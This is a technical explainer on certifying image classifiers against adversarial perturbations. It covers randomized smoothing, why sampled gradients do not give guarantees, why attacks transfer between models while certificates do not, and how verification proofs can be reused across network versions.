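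Even networks trained for certification can be slow to verify. For one of the new benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN checked six such networks on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. These timeouts can make models hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 2/255, a standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent, with 6.58 percent of images undecided. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28 percent, but 14.33 percent of images were undecided, so it may be just as robust or more so.

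Verifying many images together can save time when the network processes them in similar ways. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen analyse each image separately in the early layers, then try to prove robustness for a small group at once. If the joint proof fails, they remove the image that may not be robust and continue with the others. On networks for digits and CIFAR-10, this reduced the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5, but exact answers for such networks still take hours to compute.

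### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the input and define a smoothed classifier that returns the label the original classifier f gives most often. They prove an ℓ2 radius within which the smoothed classifier's label doesn't change. This radius depends only on how often f gives each label under the noise.

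Suppose f returns the most common label with probability p, and there are two classes. The certified radius is

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 0.84, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and the radius is about σ. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the second most common label.

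The proof bounds the worst case for a given perturbation δ. Many classifiers would return the winning label with probability p under noise centred at x. The worst case is the one whose winning label becomes least likely when the centre of the noise moves to x + δ. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Its winning label keeps more than half of the probability until the centre crosses that boundary. Every other classifier with the same p gives the winning label at least as much probability at x + δ, so the radius holds for any f, whatever its architecture.

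This also explains why the method is exact for linear classifiers, for which the worst case is the actual case. Take the earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. At x = (3, 1), the score is 8 and w has length 5, so noise with σ = 1 gives a score of 8 + 5Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. This score is positive with probability Φ(1.6), or about 0.945, and the radius is 1.6, the exact distance to the decision boundary. With σ = 2, the probability falls to Φ(0.8), but the radius is still 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

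Smoothing also gives the exact distance for g, the ReLU example. The score of g is nonlinear, but g assigns the same labels as a linear classifier, "positive" below 0.39 and "negative" above. Smoothing uses only the labels, so the misleading slope at z = 0 does not affect the result.

For a nonlinear classifier, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest input where the smoothed classifier changes its label. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier f with one feature that returns "negative" between −t and t and "positive" elsewhere. With σ = 1 and t = 0.613, f returns "positive" with probability 0.54 under noise around 0, so the certified radius there is only 0.1. But less than half of the noise falls between −t and t wherever it is centered, so the smoothed classifier returns "positive" at every input and the true distance is infinite. The certified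 label at 0 also differs from f's prediction, which is "negative".

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for p from this count, with at most a 0.1 percent chance that the limit is too high.
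4. If the limit exceeds one half, use it in place of p to compute the radius. Otherwise, return no certificate.

The guarantee is statistical, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of error per input. The number of copies also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More noise raises this cap but makes the images harder to classify. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

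Ordinary predictions need fewer copies, but the system must then sometimes decline to answer. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies and on 1 percent with 10,000.

### Why sampled slopes are not a certificate

The CLEVER score also estimates the limit L from gradients at randomly sampled points. In Goodfellow's counterexample, a staircase function kept those gradients from revealing the network's sensitivity. Singla and Feizi adopted this criticism in 2019 and classed CLEVER as an empirical estimate of a lower bound.

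Sampling can overestimate the radius even when the gradients are accurate and not hidden. Suppose a classifier receives inputs with 3,072 features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but uses only the first, which it passes to g. If the first feature is 0, the true ℓ2 distance is still 0.39. With so many dimensions, a random point in the ball of radius 1 around the input differs little from the input in any single feature. The first feature typically changes by about 0.02, and the chance that it rises by more than 0.2 is below 1 in 10²⁷. In practice, every sampled slope is therefore 0.1. With R = 1, the estimated radius is the smaller of 10 and 1, which is more than twice the true distance.

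A slope bound requires the maximum slope over the whole ball, and one steep region can determine that maximum however small the region is. Without a further assumption about how the slopes vary, no finite number of samples can rule out a steeper slope elsewhere in the ball. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it estimates a probability. A region that noise almost never reaches has almost no effect on that probability, and statistical methods can bound the remaining error for any classifier.

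## If attacks transfer between models, why do guarantees not?

A perturbation built to fool one model often fools others too, even models with a different architecture. A guarantee for one model still does not extend to another, because it would have to hold for every allowed perturbation of the second model's inputs, whereas an attack transfers if a single perturbation fools both models.

### One perturbation or every perturbation

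Transfer of an attack from f to g requires a single perturbation that changes both labels:

for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε:  f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and g(x + δ) ≠ g(x)

A guarantee for f instead covers every allowed perturbation δ, but it applies only to f. A perturbation that fools both models gives an upper bound on both minimal adversarial distances, whereas a guarantee for f gives a lower bound on f's distance alone. If both distances are below 2, one could still be 1.9 and the other 0.01.

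A guarantee for a classifier f would carry over to another classifier g if attacks transferred perfectly from g to f. Suppose f has a certified radius of r, and every perturbation below r that fools g also fools f. No perturbation below r fools f, so none fools g, and g has the same guarantee. A transfer rate of 99 percent is not enough, because a single perturbation below r that fools g but not f refutes the guarantee for g. Even a measured rate of 100 percent does not establish perfect transfer, since experiments usually try only one or a few perturbations per input.

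Attacks transfer perfectly between two networks that compute the same function, even through different internal representations, because every change to the input has the same effect on both (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, 2025). Separately trained networks rarely meet this condition. Gupta and colleagues also trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Perturbations built on some copies succeeded about as often on the others, or slightly less often. This is strong transfer, but it does not show that the networks agree on every perturbed input.

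A certificate for f protects f against transferred attacks smaller than r, because it covers every δ below that size, whether the attacker built it using g, using a large neural network or by hand. The certificate does not protect g. For example, the two linear classifiers that agreed on four data points were 1.6 and 0.1 away from their decision boundaries at one of those points.

### A direction that all linear separators share

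For linear classifiers, transfer follows from a theorem in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018). A direction is adversarial for a model at a correctly classified input if moving the input far enough in that direction changes the model's label. The paper proves that for any linearly separable data set, the direction of w*, the weights of the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier, is adversarial for every linear classifier that labels all the data correctly. The attack moves positive inputs against w* and negative inputs along it.

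The proof uses a standard fact about w*. If the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, then

w* = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙyₙxₙ

where no αᵢ is negative and the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. For any other linear classifier with weights w and constant b, this gives

w·w* = α₁y₁(w·x₁ + b) + … + αₙyₙ(w·xₙ + b)

The b terms cancel because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. If the classifier labels every training input correctly, each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive, so w·w* is positive too. Moving an input against w* therefore lowers its score at a constant rate, so any positive score eventually becomes negative.

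In the earlier data set with four inputs, w* is parallel to (4, 3). If we start at (3, 1) and move in the direction opposite to w*, f changes its label after 1.67 units and g after 0.17. These lengths are close to the ℓ2 distances from (3, 1) to the decision boundaries, which are 1.6 for f and 0.1 for g, so an attacker who knew only the data could fool both models with a perturbation of size 1.7.

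However, the theorem doesn't limit how far an input has to move. Suppose the positive inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the only negative input is (−1, 0). The maximum-margin classifier has w* = (1, 0) and b = 0. The classifier with w = (1, 99) and b = 0 also labels all three inputs correctly. Its boundary is about 1.0 from (1, 1), but moving this input against w* changes the label only after 100 units. This distance grows without limit as the second weight increases.

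Charles and colleagues prove that, for each data set, a perturbation of fixed length along w* changes the label of at least one training input, whichever linear separator is used. They then extend this to every training input, but the example above contradicts the broader claim.

Two linear classifiers can also share an adversarial direction when they learn from different samples. Suppose each sample has n inputs from the same source, and each classifier gives at least a share 1 − ρ of its own sample a correct score of 1 or more in absolute value. Charles and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

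(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

inputs from each sample. Here B limits the length of the weight vectors and R the length of the inputs. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, this is about 5,800 inputs per sample. The result again concerns directions, so it does not limit the size of the perturbations.

### Between linear classifiers and networks

Charles and colleagues prove a similar theorem for neural networks that have one layer of ReLU units, add up the units' outputs with non-negative weights, and predict "positive" when the sum exceeds a positive threshold. The inputs that such a network labels negative form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

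For these networks, the direction from any negative training input to any positive one is adversarial at every input that the network labels negative. Suppose one could move forever in this direction from some negative input without changing the label. In a convex region of this kind, one could then do the same from every other point in it, including the negative training input. But that path leads to the positive training input, which the network labels positive.

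Linear classifiers also have a convex negative region, so the direction is adversarial for them too. However, the maximum-margin direction, which is adversarial for every linear separator, need not be adversarial for a ReLU network.

Charles and colleagues show this with two positive inputs, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and one negative input, (0, −1). The maximum-margin classifier predicts "positive" when the second feature is above zero. (The network weights printed in their appendix label all three inputs negative, so the network used here is a simpler one.) Let the network compute

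max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁)

which equals |x₁|, and predict "positive" when this is above 0.5. Both models label all three inputs correctly. The table shows three perturbations of the negative input, (0, −1):

| Perturbation | ℓ2 size | Linear classifier | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | Reaches the boundary | Score does not change |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | Score does not change | Reaches the boundary |
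| (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | Reaches the boundary | Reaches the boundary |

The smallest perturbation for the linear classifier (first row) has no effect on the network at any length, and one of the smallest for the network (second row) has no effect on the linear classifier. A slightly longer version of the third row's perturbation fools both, so attacks can transfer between these models. But the linear classifier's exact radius of 1 is twice the network's true distance.

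### Testing a network with a linear stand-in

To measure how often attacks transfer in practice, Charles and colleagues trained 50 linear support vector machines (SVMs) and 50 neural networks on MNIST, each on its own random sample of 10,000 images. For each model, they perturbed 1,000 test images with an iterated gradient attack, using ℓ∞ limits from 0.01 to 0.40 on pixel values between 0 and 1. This gave 50,000 examples from the SVMs and 50,000 from the networks at each limit, which they compared with 50,000 random perturbations.

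Adversarial examples made for one SVM or neural network often fooled other models of the same type. Examples made for networks were less effective against SVMs than examples made for SVMs, but still far more effective than random noise. Examples made for SVMs did only slightly better than noise against networks.

This matters to anyone who tests a network with a linear stand-in. Testers may choose a linear model because the closed formula gives its smallest adversarial perturbations with almost no computation. Suppose a tester fits a linear model to the same data, applies its perturbations to the network and finds that few labels change. The network will look robust, as the MNIST networks did against SVM examples, but perturbations built on another network may still fool it easily.

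Using the linear model's certified radius in place of the network's is no better. The radius can be too large, as in the table above, or too small, in which case the tester would underestimate the network's robustness.

### How close are the boundaries of different models?

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to explain transfer by measuring the distance between the decision boundaries of different models. They trained three models on MNIST: logistic regression (a linear classifier), an SVM and a neural network. Taking one model as the source, they moved from each test image along a straight line in three directions:

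- towards the nearest test image of another class,
- towards an adversarial example built on the source,
- towards a random input that the source assigns to another class.

Along each line, they recorded the ℓ2 distance at which each model changed its label. The difference between two models' distances is the gap between their boundaries in that direction.

For most pairs of models and directions, the average gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the average distance from the image to the source model's boundary. When the source was logistic regression, its boundary was about 4 from the image in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary.

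Tramèr and colleagues also compared two neural networks. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 from the input on average, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap rose to 0.63. A perturbation of about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 would then reach both boundaries in an average case. The attack used perturbations of size 5, which is more than enough to cross both.

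The SVM was an exception, with much larger gaps in adversarial directions when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because their SVM used a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from all the others, which changes the attacker's optimisation problem.

### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

Part of the explanation for transfer lies in the data. Tramèr and colleagues built one perturbation without using any model: they took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and moved each image by 4 units of ℓ2 distance towards the other class. Every model they tested lost accuracy:

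| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

An accurate model has to respond to differences between the classes, so moving an image along such a difference can affect many models at once. But models can also rely on different features of the same data.

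To show this, Tramèr and colleagues changed the task of telling 3s from 7s. On the original images, attacks of ℓ2 size 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60 percent of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of each image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s.

The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product because its score includes products of features. The linear model's score has no such terms, and either pixel alone is uninformative because it can be positive or negative in both classes, so the model ignored the two pixels and relied on the rest of the image.

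Both models were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model, and changes to the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither kind of attack transferred, so an attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models at once. The images were artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural data set has this property, but the example shows that attacks need not transfer between accurate, fragile models.

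### Do nearby boundaries make a guarantee nearly portable?

If two models' boundaries lie close together, it may seem that subtracting the gap between them would turn a guarantee for one model into a guarantee for the other. For the two networks, a distance of 1.64 to the first boundary would then give a radius of 1.64 − 0.32 = 1.32 for the second.

This calculation fails even for the first network. The 1.64 is an average over test images, so many images may be much closer to the boundary. It is also the distance in a direction that an attack found, not a certified radius.

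The gap of 0.32 has the same problem, because it is an average in a direction chosen for the source model, while a guarantee for the second network depends on that network's own worst direction at each input. In the earlier example with |x₁|, the boundaries of the linear classifier and the network meet along the direction (0.5, 1), so the measured gap there would be zero, even though their minimal distances from the input are 1 and 0.5.

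The size of a perturbation relative to the boundary also affects transfer. In an appendix, Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack that searches only the region around an input where the source network is linear. They note that it may find smaller perturbations than the usual gradient attack. Only 17 percent of its perturbations transferred to a second network, compared with 95 percent for the gradient attack. For 70 percent of the inputs, none of the perturbations that fooled the source network fooled the second. High transfer rates for larger perturbations therefore do not show that two models share their smallest adversarial perturbations, which limit the certified radius.

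Testing more directions gives a fuller picture but has the same limit. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close to an image, then sampled 100 random directions in the space they span. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two ResNet architectures. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so adversarial examples fill large connected regions. Such regions are more likely than isolated points to overlap between models, which helps explain why attacks transfer.

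But 50 directions are fewer than 2 percent of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and all the distances are upper bounds because they come from an attack. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the distances much more than the architecture did, so two networks with the same architecture can have very different distances if only one had adversarial training.

A theoretical limit on transfer does not give g a guarantee either. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) extends an earlier upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers. The bound depends on how similar the gradients of the two models' losses are, how large those gradients are and how smoothly they change. A low bound would show that attacks built on f rarely fool g, but it would not rule out attacks built directly on g.

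### Transfer rates in recent models

Recent measurements show that transfer rates depend heavily on the attack, even when both models stay the same. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255. They then tested them on other convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified under three of the attacks:

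| Model | Basic iterative attack (I-FGSM) | With momentum (MI-FGSM) | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 53.4% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 81.9% |
| Swin (transformer) | 15.7% | 28.1% | 70.9% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 14.4% | 26.2% | 72.9% |
| PiT (transformer) | 11.7% | 22.5% | 61.9% |
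| ViT (transformer) | 7.5% | 14.5% | 46.3% |

The basic attack almost always fools the source but rarely fools the transformers. This is mostly because of how the attack works, and it doesn't show that transformers are safe from attacks built on convolutional networks. With the same source, images and limit, GRA, a later method designed to transfer, fools ViT 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the basic attack.

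Other studies find weaker transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. The attack in *NAT* (2025) had an average success rate of 84.0 percent against 16 convolutional models but 25.0 percent against seven transformers. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks built on Inception-v3 fooled a transformer much less often than attacks built on the transformer fooled Inception-v3.

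A stronger attack can largely remove this barrier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses a generative image model to construct perturbations. Perturbations built on each of three convolutional networks had average success rates of 89.9, 92.4 and 98.4 percent on a set of unseen models that included transformers.

Transfer also varies within a family. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer rates of 91.1 to 93.4 percent between vision transformers and 72 to 82.4 percent between convolutional networks. For the convolutional networks, the rate also depended on which model was the source.

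The training of the source matters as well. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially and obtained standard versions of the same architectures. For the main comparison, they built perturbations on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet images and both versions of each model. These are the average accuracies of the attacked models, so a lower figure means stronger transfer:

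| Source of the attack | Accuracy of standard models | Accuracy of adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training seems to help against attacks from standard models, since adversarially trained models keep 48 percent accuracy. Their accuracy falls to 13 percent when the attacks come from other adversarially trained models. A tester who used only attacks from standard models would greatly overestimate their robustness.

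Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, tested transfer with a method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. They trained a network to generate perturbations against one ResNet-18, the source, and applied them unchanged to four other ResNet-18 models and four vision transformers. The test used 9,085 CIFAR-10 images.

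The source model misclassified 2,336 of the perturbed images. The other ResNets also misclassified 82 to 91 percent of those 2,336, and the transformers 73 to 81 percent. These percentages probably overstate somewhat how well attacks transfer, because the 2,336 errors seem to include images that the source model also misclassified without a perturbation. Its accuracy on the original images was 92.38 percent, so it misclassified about 690 of them.

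The images that the source classified correctly are more informative about guarantees. The perturbations lowered the source's accuracy by only 18 points, compared with 39 to 56 points for the other ResNets and 25 to 40 points for the transformers. One of the other ResNets misclassified about 5,240 perturbed images. The source also misclassified 2,120 of these, but it withstood the same perturbation on the remaining 3,100 or so. Before the attack, that ResNet had misclassified only about 170 of the 9,085 images.

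## Can any part of a guarantee be carried to another model?

A certificate for one model carries over to another only if a further proof limits how much the two models can differ near the input. How much of the original radius applies to the second model depends on that limit.

### Two models with similar scores

Let f be a linear classifier with the score F(x) = w·x + b. Let g be any other two-class model, linear or not, that predicts from the sign of a score G(x). Suppose we can prove that the two scores differ by at most η at every point within a distance R of x. If F(x) is greater than η, then g also predicts "positive" at x, with a certified radius of at least

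min( R, (F(x) − η) / ‖w‖* )

The proof takes any perturbation δ smaller than this. Because δ is smaller than R, the limit on the difference still applies at x + δ, so G(x + δ) is at least F(x + δ) − η. The perturbation lowers F by at most ‖w‖*‖δ‖, which gives

G(x + δ) ≥ F(x) − ‖w‖*‖δ‖ − η > 0

For a negative prediction, the same formula holds with |F(x)| in place of F(x).

In the worked example, f has a score of 8 at (3, 1), and its decision boundary is an ℓ2 distance of 1.6 away. If η = 3, g has a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of (8 − 3)/5 = 1, provided R is at least 1. We cannot guarantee a larger radius from the same information, because g might have the score F − 3, which would put its decision boundary exactly 1 away. If we could prove the limit only within a distance of 0.4, the guaranteed radius would be 0.4. If η is 8 or more, we cannot guarantee any radius for g.

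The value of η depends on how we scale the scores. A model with the score 2F gives the same labels as f, but the two scores differ by 8 at (3, 1), so a direct comparison gives no certificate. If we halve 2F before comparing, the scores are identical. Multiplying G by a positive number never changes g's labels, so we can choose the scale that gives the largest radius.

With several classes, the limit η has to hold for each class's score. Two scores can then move towards each other by η each, so the gap between them can shrink by up to 2η. In the earlier three-class example, the gaps at (3, 1) are 8 and 7, and the ℓ2 norms of the weight differences are 5 and 4. With η = 1, the radii for the two rivals are (8 − 2)/5 = 1.2 and (7 − 2)/4 = 1.25, so g keeps the smaller radius, 1.2.

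### A small change in the weights

If g is linear and we know its weights, the distance formula gives its exact radius, so we don't need to transfer a guarantee from f. A bound is useful when we know only the size of the change from f to g, as when we want one certificate to cover every version of f that rounding its weights could produce.

Suppose g has weights w + v and a constant b + c, where ‖v‖* is at most α and |c| is at most β. Changing the weights lowers the score at x by at most α‖x‖ + β and raises the dual norm by at most α. Every such g therefore has a certified radius of at least

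(F(x) − α‖x‖ − β) / (‖w‖* + α)

as long as the numerator is positive. At (3, 1), the input has an ℓ2 norm of √10, or about 3.16. With α = 0.1 and an unchanged constant, the radius is 7.68/5.1, or about 1.51, compared with 1.6 for f. For a digit image with 784 pixels, rounding that moves each weight by at most 0.001 gives an α of at most 0.001·√784 = 0.028.

### For a network, the difference needs its own proof

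The score bound also applies when g is a neural network, but then finding η is itself a verification task. Take the one-unit network from earlier, with the score 1 − 0.1z − 5·max(0, z − 0.2), and the linear classifier f with the score 1 − 0.1z. At z = 0, the two have the same score and the same slope. The radius of f is 10, and the true distance for the network is about 0.392. The table shows what the bound gives for several values of R:

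| R | η | (F(0) − η) / ‖w‖* | Radius for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | None |

The bound comes very close to the true distance, but almost all of the information in it comes from η. To find η, we had to know how the network behaves at every point within R, which is what a verifier must establish for a certificate. For a larger network, one could combine both models into a single network that outputs the difference of their scores and give it to a verifier, but verifying g directly will usually be simpler. Measuring the difference at sampled points is not enough, for the same reason that sampled slopes are not a certificate.

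Comparing two networks is more promising when they are closely related. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes methods that use the similar structure of two networks to analyse the difference between them. Other methods verify a simplified version of a network, built so that the proof can be adapted to the original.

### A linear classifier on top of a network

Many systems pass each input through a pretrained network, the encoder, which turns it into a shorter list of numbers called a representation. Developers then train only a linear classifier, the head, on these representations. The distance formula is exact for the head, but it measures changes to the representation, whereas an attacker changes the input.

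A limit on the encoder's sensitivity turns the head's radius into a radius for the input. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor of at most L, an input perturbation of size r moves the representation by at most Lr, so the head's radius is divided by L. Suppose the head is the example classifier and an image has the representation (3, 1). The head's radius is 1.6, and with L = 4 the image has a certified radius of 0.4. If L holds only within a distance R of the image, the certified radius cannot exceed R.

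Part of the proof carries over here because L describes only the encoder. Once L has been proved, it can be used with any head on the same encoder, and only the scores and dual norms must be computed for each new head.

Dividing the head's radius by L can give a radius smaller than the true one. Suppose an encoder leaves the first feature unchanged and multiplies the second by 10, so L = 10. A head that uses only the first feature has the same distance to its boundary in the input as in the representation, but dividing by L makes the radius ten times too small. For linear encoders, Steunou and colleagues avoid this by combining the encoder's weights with the head's. One of their encoders is principal component analysis, which describes an image by its position along a few perpendicular directions. Combining a head with this encoder leaves the ℓ2 norm of the head's weights unchanged, so the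 head's ℓ2 radius is also the exact radius for the image.

For nonlinear heads, Steunou and colleagues multiply a limit on the head's sensitivity by a limit on the encoder's. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the encoder's limit lies between the length of the largest column of its matrix and the sum of all the column lengths. For a digit image, the sum can be up to 784 times the largest length. Their experiments put a small nonlinear network after the encoder and measure accuracy under attack. The version with many zero entries did better, but this result is not a certificate.

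### How much robustness do new heads inherit?

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, apply the same idea to large pretrained encoders. They prove that a prediction is robust if no permitted perturbation moves the representation further than its ℓ2 distance to the head's decision boundary. This criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because the largest movement may not be in a direction that changes the head's prediction.

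They took two adversarially trained encoders, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They then trained linear heads for three new tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes).

| Encoder | New task | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
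| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the criterion also withstood the attack. But Nern and colleagues estimated how far the representation can move by attacking the encoder, and an attack may miss the largest movement, so the last column does not show certified accuracy. They suggest deriving guarantees for new heads from such attacks, but a guarantee would require a proven upper limit on the movement, not an estimate.

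The ImageNet encoder transferred a great deal of robustness to one task and none to another. Under attack, its representations moved by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet images, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. With its weights unchanged, the encoder was about 42 times as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing as on the images it was trained on. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the data sets, since the small images had to be enlarged to ImageNet's resolution. A sensitivity limit proved only around ImageNet images would not apply to the clothing task.

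They also prove that an attack can raise the average loss by at most a constant times the average movement of the representation, where the constant depends on the loss function and the head's weights. Estimating the movement requires no labels, so one can do it before choosing a task. In their experiments, the bound was between about 9 and 55 times the measured increase, so it gives little idea of the actual loss.

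None of this applies once training also changes the encoder. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, training the whole network on CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy from 70.9 to 94.2 percent but lowered accuracy under attack from 42.2 to 3.9 percent. With the ImageNet encoder, the same procedure raised accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST from 0 to 63.5 percent. The encoder's original sensitivity did not predict either result. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) also finds that training only the head preserves inherited robustness best. The other methods it compares get most of their robustness from adversarial training on the new task.

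### Reusing the proof of an earlier version

Developers often modify a network after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights or training it a little further. A verifier would normally then start from scratch. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save part of this work by reusing the way the verifier divided the problem the first time.

When a branch-and-bound verifier splits ReLU units into "on" and "off" cases, the splits form a tree. A successful proof covers every case at the ends of the branches. For a modified network with the same architecture, the tool IVAN proceeds as follows:

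1. Remove splits from the old tree that did little to improve the bounds.
2. Take the remaining cases as the starting point and compute new bounds for each with the modified network's weights.
3. Split any case that is still unproved, with a preference for units whose splits worked well before.
4. Stop when every case has a proof or the verifier finds a counterexample.

In a small example with four ReLU units, verifying the modified network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old cases takes five, and removing an unhelpful split first reduces this to three. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as ordinary verification on digit and CIFAR-10 networks, and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

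The old tree is still a valid way to divide the problem because each unit of the modified network must also be either on or off. A badly chosen tree can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate. The old bounds depend on the old weights, so IVAN recalculates them. If the modification has made the network fragile, the verifier still returns a counterexample.

Ugare and colleagues also prove that if the weights change by less than a certain amount, the new bounds will succeed in every old case without further splits. Within that limit the guarantee carries over, much as it does under the weight-change bound for linear classifiers. They find that the trees of the two networks often remain similar after larger changes, but only the new calculation can show whether the guarantee still holds.

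### Sharing proofs within one network

Verifiers can also reuse work between different questions about the same network. For example, if an attacker may alter any three pixels of an image, a verifier must cover a huge number of pixel combinations. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that shares parts of proofs between such questions.

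For each question, the verifier works through the network layer by layer and computes a range of possible values for every unit. Suppose it has proved that all values within certain ranges after the second layer lead to the right label. These ranges form a template, and if the ranges for a later question fit inside it, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a network with seven layers that each take the same amount of computation, this saves five sevenths of the work for that question.

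A useful template must cover many questions but stay narrow enough to permit a proof. These aims conflict when different units are unstable, meaning free to switch on and off, for different questions. The template must include every unit that is unstable for any question it covers, and each one makes the bounds less precise.

Das and colleagues measured how often templates matched in 12 networks. After the second layer of the digit networks, one template covered roughly 80 percent of the questions for a network trained with one certification method and less than 60 percent for a network trained with another. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks generally had lower rates.

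They then tested verification speed on 750,000 questions per network. An existing strategy, which always places templates after the second and third layers, made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14 percent slower on others. Their tool, FastCert, first tries 200 questions per image, then chooses suitable layers or uses no templates. For one adversarially trained digit network, FastCert raised the share of matching questions from 0.5 to 88.7 percent. Across all tests, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing strategy.

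These gains apply to one network at a time, because each template is proven for the particular layers that follow it. If another network has different weights in those layers, the same ranges may lead to a different label, so the template needs a new proof.

### Methods that work for many models

A certification method can be called "model-agnostic" even though its certificates need not apply to every model. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026), the term means that the method's guarantees do not depend on how a network was trained. The method runs several verifiers from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as one certifies the input. On one digit-recognition network, the slower verifier alone certified 22 percent of images in 156 minutes, partly because it often failed to finish its calculation. Running a faster verifier first raised this to 36 percent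 and reduced the time to 72 minutes.

Both verifiers use the network's weights, so each new network requires running the whole procedure again. The procedure itself carries over, as does the proof that it never certifies a fragile input. Randomized smoothing needs only a model's labels, not its weights, but those labels must still come from the model being certified.

Even the amount of testing can be the same for every model. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw a random sample of inputs and record the model's confidence on each input and its distance to the nearest adversarial example. If no sampled input has both a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, such inputs are probably rare in the whole population.

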